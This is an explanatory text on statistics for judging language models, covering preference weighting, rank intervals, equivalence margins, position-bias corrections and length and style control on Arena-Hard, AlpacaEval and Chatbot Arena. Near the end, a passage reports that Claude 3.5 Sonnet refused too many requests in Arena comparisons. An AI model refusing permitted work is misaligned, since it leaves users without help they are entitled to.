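*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, which compares models with GPT-4-0314 on 500 difficult prompts. The judge again chooses among five verdicts, and a big loss counts against a model more than a small one. LMSYS's announcement of the benchmark, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), reports that this weighting helps to separate models. But a rule can separate models more clearly without measuring quality any better. In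 the example, triple weights turn a lead of two standard errors for A into a lead of three for B, and the statistics alone cannot show which result is right.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* averages Arena-Hard verdicts on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, so a strong win is twice as far from a tie as a slight one. The verdicts are probably the same ones that Li and colleagues used. Here are the averages as percentages next to the published scores:

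| Model | Published score | Evenly spaced average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 79.3 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.2 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 78.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 77.9 | 65.5 |
| Athene-70B | 77.6 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.6 | 50.8 |

GPT-4o moves ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Athene-70B rises from fifth to third among these models. Gemini 1.5 Flash moves from just below to just above the reference model, which scores 50 by definition. Most of the ranking stays the same. Among the models with both scores, those that changed places were at most 1.4 points apart on the published scale, where intervals typically extend two to three points on either side. The published scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit rather than a plain average, so the weights may not explain every change. Neither method gives good reason to trust the exact order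 of the top five.

### Keeping or discarding the strength of a preference

Recording only which answer won discards how much better it was, which can matter a great deal. A 60% win rate looks the same whether the losses were narrow or severe. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues for using language models mainly to pick the better answer, but accepts that this is not enough for setting safety thresholds or weighing costs against benefits.

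Strength is only useful if the judge measures it consistently, and different judges can use the same labels differently. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus tended not to call one answer "significantly better", while GPT-4 Turbo gave much harsher verdicts when a mistake led to a wrong final answer. The two judges' verdicts were at most one step apart on the five-step scale in 80% of cases. But "slightly better" and "much better" are also one step apart, so this measure ignores the difference that the weights depend on.

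In the example with triple weights, suppose a more lenient judge prefers the same answer on every prompt but calls only 10 of B's 40 wins strong. B now has 30 + 3 × 10 = 60 points, level with A. If the judge calls only nine strong, A leads. The winner changes only because this judge is less ready to call a win strong.

Numerical scores can be just as hard to interpret. Sood reanalysed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored between 0 and 1, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers and at least 0.85 to 86%, while GPT-5 gave at least 0.85 to only 48%. With scores this bunched, the gap between 0.85 and 0.90 probably means something different from the gap between 0.70 and 0.75.

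Sood concludes that the judge is better at ordering answers than at measuring them. When the judge gave two answers to the same prompt different scores, it favored the one GPT-5 preferred 84.6% of the time. But that figure comes from only 26 comparisons, 18 of which included an answer from a model set up to be unhelpful. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on all 18 of those and on only four of the other eight. The test therefore shows that the judge can recognize a bad answer, but gives little evidence about whether it can order two good ones.

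If judges apply a scale inconsistently, an evaluator has good reason not to count a strong win three times as much as a slight one. The labels may still be worth collecting, because the evaluator can publish the numbers of slight and strong wins separately and let readers apply their own weights. Specific labels are also easier to apply consistently. Two judges are more likely to agree that an answer "contains an error that makes the result unusable" than that it is "much worse".

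### Raw rank and rank spread

After deciding how to count each comparison, an evaluator still needs a rule for turning ratings into leaderboard ranks. Arena's raw rank orders models by rating, however small the gaps. Previously, models could share a rank, and on 5 November 2025 Arena listed two Anthropic models in joint first place.

The rank spread next to it comes from the rating intervals. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own.

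A model with few votes can have a wide rank spread. In a copy of the table in Cherry AI's *Model Rankings*, GLM-4.6V is 88th, with a rating of 1378 ± 11 from 2,819 votes and a spread of 69 to 101. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is 89th, with a rating of 1375 ± 4 from 33,929 votes and a spread of 82 to 98. GLM-4.6V could plausibly rank well above or slightly below the other model's entire range.

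Readers often take overlapping intervals to mean that two models are equally good, but this is a mistake. An example in LMArena's announcement of its ranking code gives these ratings:

| Model | Rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1074.5 | 1067.2 to 1081.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.3 | 1055.3 to 1067.2 |

The intervals just overlap, by 0.03 points before rounding. But for both ratings to be at the touching ends of their intervals, DeepSeek's would have to be about as low as is plausible and Gemini's about as high, and it is unlikely that both errors are that large and in those directions. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths:

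√(7.3² + 6.0²) ≈ 9.4 points

DeepSeek's lead is 13.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 23. The interval is approximate because ratings from the same fit are not completely independent, but DeepSeek is probably ahead.

Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates reaches twice the half-width, but a gap of 1.4 times the half-width is enough for the interval on the difference to exclude zero. Some pairs that a direct test would separate therefore count as interchangeable in the rank spread. The share of model pairs that a benchmark separates "with confidence" also leaves out such pairs, because Li and colleagues count only pairs whose intervals do not overlap.

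Intervals can also overlap because there are too few votes to measure the difference precisely. Two models with ratings of 1400 ± 21 and 1380 ± 21 could be level or more than 40 points apart. Showing that they are equally good requires positive evidence that the difference is small.

### Practical equivalence

A margin of practical equivalence is the largest difference between two models that would not affect the decision at hand. For instance, a company might decide that switching to a new model isn't worth the trouble unless it would win at least 52% of decisive comparisons with the current one. On the usual leaderboard scale, this corresponds to a margin of

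400 × log₁₀(0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 14 points

The evaluator then compares the margin with an interval for the difference between the models. Using a 90% interval is common and amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely between −14 and +14 | The models are practically equivalent |
| Entirely above +14 or entirely below −14 | One model is better by enough to matter |
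| Anything else | The data do not settle the question |

For DeepSeek and Gemini, the 90% interval runs from about 5 to 21 points. DeepSeek is probably better, but perhaps not by enough to justify a switch. With many more votes, an interval might run from 3 to 7 points, which would show a real difference that is too small to matter to this company.

Showing that two models are equivalent can take many votes. Even if the models split the decisive votes evenly, it takes about 1,700 decisive votes to bring a 90% interval within two percentage points of 50%. With 100 decisive votes, the interval extends about eight points on either side, so an even split is compatible with one model winning 58% of the time.

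The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that gives the desired answer. With a margin of 4 points, the interval of 5 to 21 shows that DeepSeek is better by enough to matter. With 14 points, the result is inconclusive, and with 25 points, the two models are practically equivalent. Each margin might be reasonable for some purpose, but a company that sells one of the models has a reason to prefer the margin that favors it.

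The same applies to the score gap that counts as a win and to the weight of a strong preference. In the example with A and B, anyone who has seen the counts knows that A wins if the weight is below 1.5 and B wins if it is above 1.5. An evaluator can tune a margin on one set of models and then test it on another, which would also be a fairer test of WildBench's 500-character rule.

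## Correcting for the order in which answers are shown

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Evaluators measure this position bias with a swap test, in which the judge sees the same two answers twice, once in each order. If the judge has to pick a side each time, a pair of answers has four possible outcomes. Suppose models A and B produce these results on 100 prompts:

| Outcome | Pairs | Winner with A first | Winner with A second |
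|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A's answer both times | 30 | A | A |
| Judge prefers B's answer both times | 20 | B | B |
| Judge picks the first slot both times | 40 | A | B |
| Judge picks the second slot both times | 10 | B | A |

Half of the pairs have a consistent winner, and on the other half the verdict changes when the answers trade places. A's score depends on how the evaluator handles this:

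| Procedure | A's score |
|---|---|
| Always show A first | 30 + 40 = 70% |
| Always show A second | 30 + 10 = 40% |
| Average the two orders | (70 + 40) / 2 = 55% |
| Count inconsistent pairs as ties, worth half a win | 30 + 50/2 = 55% |
| Drop inconsistent pairs | 30 / 50 = 60% |

An evaluator who runs each comparison once, always in the same order, can make either model win by choosing whose answer appears first. The bias would not be visible in the results. A 70% win rate on 100 prompts is more than four standard errors above 50%, even if the order caused it, and more prompts would only make the win look more certain.

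When each pair is judged in both orders, A has 10 more consistent wins than B, with a standard error of about 7, so its lead could be chance. The first slot won 30 more of the inconsistent pairs than the second slot, also with a standard error of about 7. These 100 pairs are much better evidence that the judge favours the first slot than that A is the better model.

Inconsistent verdicts can come from chance as well as position bias. A judge that tossed a coin every time would also be inconsistent on about half of the pairs, but each slot would win about 25 of those inconsistent pairs. The gap between 40 and 10 indicates a preference for one slot.

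Averaging the two orders gives the same score here as counting disagreements as ties only because the judge could not declare a tie. If it could, it might prefer A in one order and declare a tie in the other. Averaging would then give A three quarters of a point, while requiring a win in both orders would give it half a point.

Dropping inconsistent pairs has the same effect as dropping other ties. It can reverse the ranking of two models that are each compared with the same reference model, but it can't change which model wins a direct match.

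### Where the swap rule comes from

In 1977, the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons to account for order effects.

The usual corrections for language-model judges date from 2023. One, used by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues on MT-Bench, counts a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order of the answers. Another averages the judge's scores over the two orders. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used it in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, which reported at around the same time that changing the order could change which model came out ahead. The judges of 2023 are long out of date, but several studies from 2026 find strong position bias in later ones.

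### How strongly judges favour a slot

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 65,208 language-model verdicts from four datasets. In the largest, 18 judges compared 45 models' answers to 990 questions, often in both orders. The paper summarizes each judge's position bias as D, the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the chance that it picks the second. D is 1 for a judge that always picks the first answer, 0 for one with no preference and −1 for one that always picks the second.

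| Judge | Picks the first of two equal answers | D | 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 95% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 89% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59% | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| kimi-k2-thinking-turbo | 56% | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| deepseek-chat | 47% | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14% | −0.71 | 0.49 |

No single correction would suit all of these judges, because most favour the answer shown first but Llama-4-Scout strongly favours the one shown second. The most extreme judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the answer shown first in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs.

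### Why averaging makes a judge look less sensitive

When two answers are equally good, averaging the two orders removes position bias, because each answer gets the better slot once and so scores 50%. But averaging also makes the judge look worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, so that D is 0.8. Suppose also that A's answer is slightly better, and that without the bias the judge would prefer it 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). The bias multiplies the first answer's odds by nine.

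1. When A is first, its odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, and it wins 93.1% of the time.
2. When A is second, its odds are 1.5 / 9, or 1 to 6, and it wins 14.3% of the time.
3. The average is 53.7%, so most of A's lead has disappeared.

The lead shrinks because the slot pushes both win rates towards 0% or 100%, where a difference in quality has little effect on them. On the log-odds scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses, A's lead falls from 0.405 to 0.148, or 37% of its true size. Liu and colleagues prove that for answers of nearly equal quality, the share of the lead that remains is 1 − D², which is 36% here.

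Their statistical model, also called OSCAR, avoids this by estimating the effect of the slot directly. It gives the probability that the first answer wins as

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = γ(s₁ − s₂) + β + length term + family term

Here s₁ and s₂ are the quality scores of the two models. γ is how strongly a difference in quality affects the judge's verdicts, β is the judge's preference for the answer shown first, and D = tanh(β/2). The length and family terms cover its preferences for longer or shorter answers and for models from its own family. Each judge has its own γ, β and preferences for length and family. A tie counts as half a win.

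Liu and colleagues checked the 1 − D² prediction on real judges. They estimated position biases and quality scores on 594 questions, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the position term. Three of the 18 judges had a sensitivity of zero in one of the fits, so the ratio between their two fits was unusable. For the other 15, predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a log scale. Including the position term raised Llama-4-Scout's fitted sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67.

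Averaging matched orders preserved 93% of the typical judge's corrected sensitivity, 71% of gemma-3n-E4B's and 54% of Llama-4-Scout's. Averaging therefore reduces sensitivity only a little for most judges but a great deal for the most biased ones.

If a single judge compares every pair of models equally often in both orders, the shrinkage makes leads look smaller but does not change which model is ahead. It causes problems when an evaluator combines several judges and drops the insensitive ones or gives them less weight. On three of the four datasets, correcting for position changed which three judges ranked lowest. On UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th out of 20.

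Some biased judges showed no sensitivity to quality even after the correction, including Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on the dataset with 990 questions. If a judge almost always picks the first answer, its verdicts contain almost no information about quality for a statistical model to recover.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) shows that averaging also distorts the Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer A to B and B to C at odds of 4 to 1 each. The Bradley-Terry model then implies odds of 16 to 1 for A against C. With a D of 0.8, the averaged win rates are 64% for each of the first two pairs and 82% for A against C. But a Bradley-Terry model that matches the two 64% rates predicts only 76% for A against C, so no set of strengths fits all three.

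### Better predictions, and a new leader on MT-Bench

Liu and colleagues tested how much position matters by predicting verdicts on prompts left out of the fit. They scored the predictions by log loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the judge's verdict. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

Adding position to a model with only quality scores and sensitivities cut the loss by 14–23% across the four datasets. On the largest dataset, the loss fell from 0.623 to 0.482. Adding the length and family terms then reduced it very little, with a clear further drop only on the Chatbot Arena data. Position therefore explains a large part of these judges' choices, but this doesn't by itself show that the corrected ranking of models is better.

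The ranking can be tested on MT-Bench because people also voted on the same answers. The data contain 9,706 verdicts from 20 judges on six models. Adding the position term moves GPT-4 from second to first, ahead of Anthropic's claude-v1, and leaves the other four models in place. The corrected ranking exactly matches the one Liu and colleagues built from 1,689 human votes.

This is a real reversal, but both models date from 2023, and they were two close leaders among only six models. A correction that swapped them at random would have had an even chance of agreeing with people. Predictions of individual human votes provide somewhat broader evidence. The position term lowered their log loss from 0.569 to 0.560, an improvement of only 1.5%, though the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Liu and colleagues tested averaging only on the largest dataset, so the result does not show that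 averaging the orders would have left claude-v1 on top.

Ignoring bias did much more damage in simulations, where the right answer is known. Liu and colleagues simulated eight models and five biased judges, and put the wordier answer first on 85% of prompts. With 10,000 verdicts, OSCAR found the best model in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 12 for a version that corrected only for length. When they left out all the bias terms, the 95% intervals contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts and 36% with 10,000. The figure fell because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. These results are a best case for OSCAR, since the simulated judges followed OSCAR's equation.

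### The favoured slot can depend on the prompt

OSCAR gives each judge one position bias per dataset. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that rearranging the prompt alone can change the direction of this bias.

They had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compare the summaries. They first had to control for length, because the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons between the original drafts. They had the models rewrite their summaries until each was within 10% of a target length, set at a tenth of the article's length. The average length gap between winner and loser fell from 13–14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Rewriting can also change the content, so length may not explain the whole drop.

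With the lengths nearly equal, they ran swap tests on 1,200 pairs per judge, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The judges had to pick a side. They were inconsistent on 24–53% of pairs, divided between the two slots as follows:

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
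|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The first summary is next to the article when the article comes first, and the second is next to it when the summaries come first. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight settings, though by only one point for GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the first summary won 76% of comparisons with the article first and 41% with the summaries first. An evaluator who measured the bias with one layout and applied the correction to the other would make the bias worse.

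Some of the inconsistency is random. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts on 50 of the articles, with the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b gave a different verdict about 15% of the time. Its 24% inconsistency in the swap test is not much higher. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts on repetition but 46% after a swap, so almost all of its inconsistency comes from the order.

### Letting the judge declare a tie

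Forcing a choice may cause part of the order effect, because a judge that sees no difference between two answers still has to pick the first or the second. We also can't tell how often this happens from forced choices alone. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same forced-choice results are compatible with any rate of underlying ties.

Adding an "Equal" option on its own increased inconsistency in six of the eight settings. Zarei and colleagues' measure also counts a pair as inconsistent if the judge picks a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%, so the option changed how it chose between the two summaries.

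The researchers had more success when they combined the option with reflection. The judge first wrote an analysis of each summary without naming a winner. It then used these analyses to compare the summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Each range covers the eight combinations of judge and layout:

| Prompt | Inconsistent pairs | Pairs with a consistent winner |
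|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, forced choice | 24–53% | 47–76% |
| Four criteria, forced choice, no reflection | 33–82% | 18–67% |
| Four criteria, "Equal" option and reflection | 11–36% | 9–29% |

The combination reduced inconsistency by 44–65% in every setting compared with judging the four criteria without either change. Compared with a simple overall verdict, it reduced inconsistency in seven settings but increased it from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

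Most of the added consistency comes from ties. With both changes, the judges chose "Equal" in both orders on 51–67% of pairs. "Equal" may be the right answer when comparing the fluency of two short, well-written summaries. But when GPT-4o-mini picked a side in both orders, it chose the same position both times about as often as it chose the same summary both times. The study also has no human judgments, so it does not show that combining the changes makes the verdicts more accurate.

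The results also raise some doubt about counting an inconsistent pair as a tie. That rule makes most sense if judges choose by position when two answers are equally good. Zarei and colleagues think they do, but pairs with inconsistent verdicts were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the others. This gives their explanation little support, though it doesn't refute it, because two summaries can be similar without being equally good.

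### Order inside a scoring rubric

Scoring each answer separately avoids having to choose which one to show first. But the judge may still read a list, such as a rubric describing what each score from 1 to 5 means. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order of that list for six judges.

Across ten orders, every score appeared in every position equally often, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite tendency, choosing the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%.

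Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt, once by their scores with the usual order from 1 to 5 and once by their average scores over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest position bias, changed its top answer on 21–38% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, because answers often share a whole-number score and averaging over ten orders can separate them, but the changes still matter to anyone who uses such scores to pick one answer.

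When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion up or down the list also shifted its average score by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Xu and colleagues do not report how often this changed which answer scored highest.

Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging over several random orders worked about as well as a perfectly balanced set of orders. Where averaging helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did. Averaging improved agreement with human scores mainly for judges with a strong bias. A swap test cannot detect this kind of bias if both runs use the same rubric, because the scores or criteria are listed in the same order each time.

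### Choosing a correction

| Procedure | Judge calls per pair | A's score in the opening example | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize the order | 1 | 55% on average | Single verdicts still depend on the slot, and leads look too small |
| Average both orders | 2 | 55% | Leads look too small, especially with a strongly biased judge |
| Count inconsistent pairs as ties | 2 | 55% | A strong slot preference looks like equal quality |
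| Drop inconsistent pairs | 2 | 60% | The remaining pairs may not be typical |
| Model the order | 1 or 2 | 55.5% | Bias that varies from prompt to prompt |

Randomizing the order takes the fewest judge calls, and it often uses them more efficiently than it seems to. In the opening example, one call per prompt in random order gives A's score a standard error of about 5 points. Judging both orders reduces it to 3.5, but so does using the second 100 calls on 100 new prompts. If new prompts are easy to find, judging both orders adds no precision here, though it does show how biased the judge is and which verdicts depend on the order.

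Dropping inconsistent pairs leaves verdicts that rarely contradict each other. In the forced-choice data from Zarei and colleagues, when all three comparisons in a group of three summaries had a consistent winner, at most 1.7% of groups formed a cycle, in which the judge preferred the first summary to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups qualified, depending on the judge and layout, so the rule can throw away most of the data.

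A statistical model can use all of the verdicts. In the opening example, A's log-odds of winning are 0.85 when it is first and −0.41 when it is second. Half their sum, 0.22, measures A's lead and corresponds to a 55.5% win rate. Half their difference, 0.63, measures the judge's preference for the first slot and corresponds to a D of 0.30, so averaging loses very little here.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who shows two models in only one order, and has no other data, cannot separate the difference in quality from the effect of position. Cai and colleagues show that with three or more models, an evaluator can sometimes separate them without swapping the order. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A. The true differences in quality must cancel out around this loop, so anything left over comes from position. This doesn't work if every model is compared only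 with a reference model and always appears first. All of them then get the same advantage, so they still rank correctly against each other, but the evaluator can't tell whether any of them beats the reference model.

Cai and colleagues also tested real data from five order-sensitive judges, with only 5% of the comparisons shown in swapped order. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human votes, while fits with a position term for each judge stayed stable. Arena's correction for visitors who favour the model on the left works the same way.

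Randomizing the display order or averaging over both orders is probably enough for an evaluator with one mildly biased judge. A position term is most useful when the judges differ widely in their biases or when the display order is already unbalanced. Fitting this term requires a record of which answer the judge saw first. A dataset that lists the winner first in every row has lost that information, so it can't be corrected for order.

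## Adjusting for length and style

An evaluator can remove position bias by showing the answers in both orders, because order has nothing to do with quality. Length is harder to adjust for, since a longer answer may win because it contains more or only because it looks more thorough.

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts, in balanced order and without ties:

| | Prompts | A's wins | A's win rate |
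|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

A's 56% win rate is almost four standard errors above 50%, but A is ahead only because it wrote the longer answer on 80% of prompts. The longer answer won 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it.

To estimate the result at equal length, the evaluator adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

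P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB + γz)))

The variable z is 1 when A's answer is longer, −1 when B's is longer and 0 when they are equally long, and γ is the judge's preference for the longer answer. A's log-odds of winning are 0.405 when its answer is longer and −0.405 when it is shorter. As with the position term, half their sum, 0, is A's lead, and half their difference, 0.405, is γ. Setting z to 0 gives an adjusted win rate of 50%, so A no longer leads. The adjusted rate has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 1.6 for the raw rate, because half of the estimate comes from only 200 prompts.

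### Length control in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares models with a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They gave the log-odds that model m beats reference model b on instruction x as

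(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψm − ψb) × dx

The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, d. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. After fitting the equation, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all the instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate in that the reference model scores 50% against itself.

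These are some of the changes on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Length relative to reference | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 drafts | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
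| Guanaco-13B | 87% | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

The Snorkel model led Claude 3 Opus by 5.9 points before the correction and trailed it by 10.4 afterwards. Both gaps are large for a test with 805 instructions, so the reversal is probably not due to chance. Guanaco's fall of 12 places matters much less, because it lost only half a point and many models had similar scores.

Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either concise or as detailed as possible, to see how easily a model could inflate its score. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, since asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

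Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena voters like long answers too, so the higher correlation shows that length control brings a model judge closer to people, but not that it isolates quality. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) estimated that the length difference in an average comparison was worth 41 rating points among Arena voters and 48 among model judges on WildBench. At the time, only 50 points separated the Arena's first and tenth models.

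### Style control in the Arena

The Arena's correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, covers the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the fit uses a normalized version of

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

The Arena's formula treats an answer of 40 tokens as much longer than one of 20, but answers of 520 and 500 tokens as nearly the same length. AlpacaEval's formula treats both pairs as a difference of 20. The Arena also estimates one length effect for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model.

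LMSYS compared the ranks with different sets of controls. Several models could share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini went from ten ranks above Claude 3 Opus to eight below it in the overall ranking. On hard prompts, Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. The overall leader stayed the same, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with it on hard prompts.

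Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. Yet controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone did. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so when LMSYS left length out, the formatting terms absorbed part of its effect and the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. So the choice of which features to control for is also a convention, and it can move a model by several ranks.

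In other data, including most of the datasets used to test OSCAR, length matters less. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found a clear but small preference for longer answers on MT-Bench. Their corrected ranking ordered about one in ten pairs of models differently, but it also corrected for position and for judges favouring models from their own family, so length may explain little of the change.

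Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled version appears to be the default for text, so a text rating quoted from the site is probably an adjusted one. In August 2025, Arena switched the search leaderboard's default to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the usual setting. In a 2026 forum thread, *Text style control is out of sync*, a user noticed that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data, and an Arena employee treated this as an error and fixed it.

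### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, people questioned the Arena results of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said it would add Meta's public version, and tightened its policies.

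Style may have won votes here, but the statement doesn't establish that, because training a model on human preferences can make its answers better as well as longer and friendlier. A gap between the two versions also wouldn't be a reversal, because they are different models. Comparing the experimental version's rating with and without style control would be a more direct test.

Even that test would miss any feature left out of the fit, such as a cheerful tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the Arena's correction to sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but cautioned that positive answers may also tend to be better. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that sentiment was worth about 8 rating points with human voters and almost nothing with model judges.

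### Is length a bias or part of the quality?

The main reason to adjust for length is that a model can score higher by writing longer answers without becoming more useful. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers with the same content, one of them padded with authoritative-sounding phrases, and always preferred the padded one. It also always preferred an answer with Markdown to the same answer without it. But it penalized answers with obvious filler, so it favored the appearance of substance, which a word count captures only roughly.

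However, users receive the model's answer at its original length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. A length correction removes the benefit of that explanation along with the benefit of padding. Scale AI's arena raises the same problem with speed, because it controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Controlling for loading time helps researchers compare the text of two answers, but it excludes a real drawback for users who have to wait for a slow response.

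A length correction can also reduce the penalty for bad answers. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that GPT-4o-mini's list-heavy style and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tendency to refuse too many requests both stood out in comparisons between the two models. Refusals are short and often lose, so a fit with a length term may attribute some of those losses to brevity and raise the rating of a model that refuses too often.

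Dubois and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this problem. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference model's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the fitted model attributed the losses to length. AlpacaEval therefore penalizes large length effects, which reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

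### What comparisons alone cannot show

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that this problem has no purely statistical solution if every answer has its own unknown quality. They start from a model in which the log-odds that answer a beats answer b, with a shown first, are

θa − θb + c(xa − xb) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. Suppose that, with no position bias, the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 65% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.6. Very different explanations fit equally well:

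| Taste for elaboration, c | Quality lead of the elaborate answer | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 65% |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 65% |

The same is true of any number of answers. Adding k to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting k from c, the bonus for elaboration, leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. A swap test can still reveal κ, but only the sum of an elaborate answer's quality and c can be estimated from the data. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

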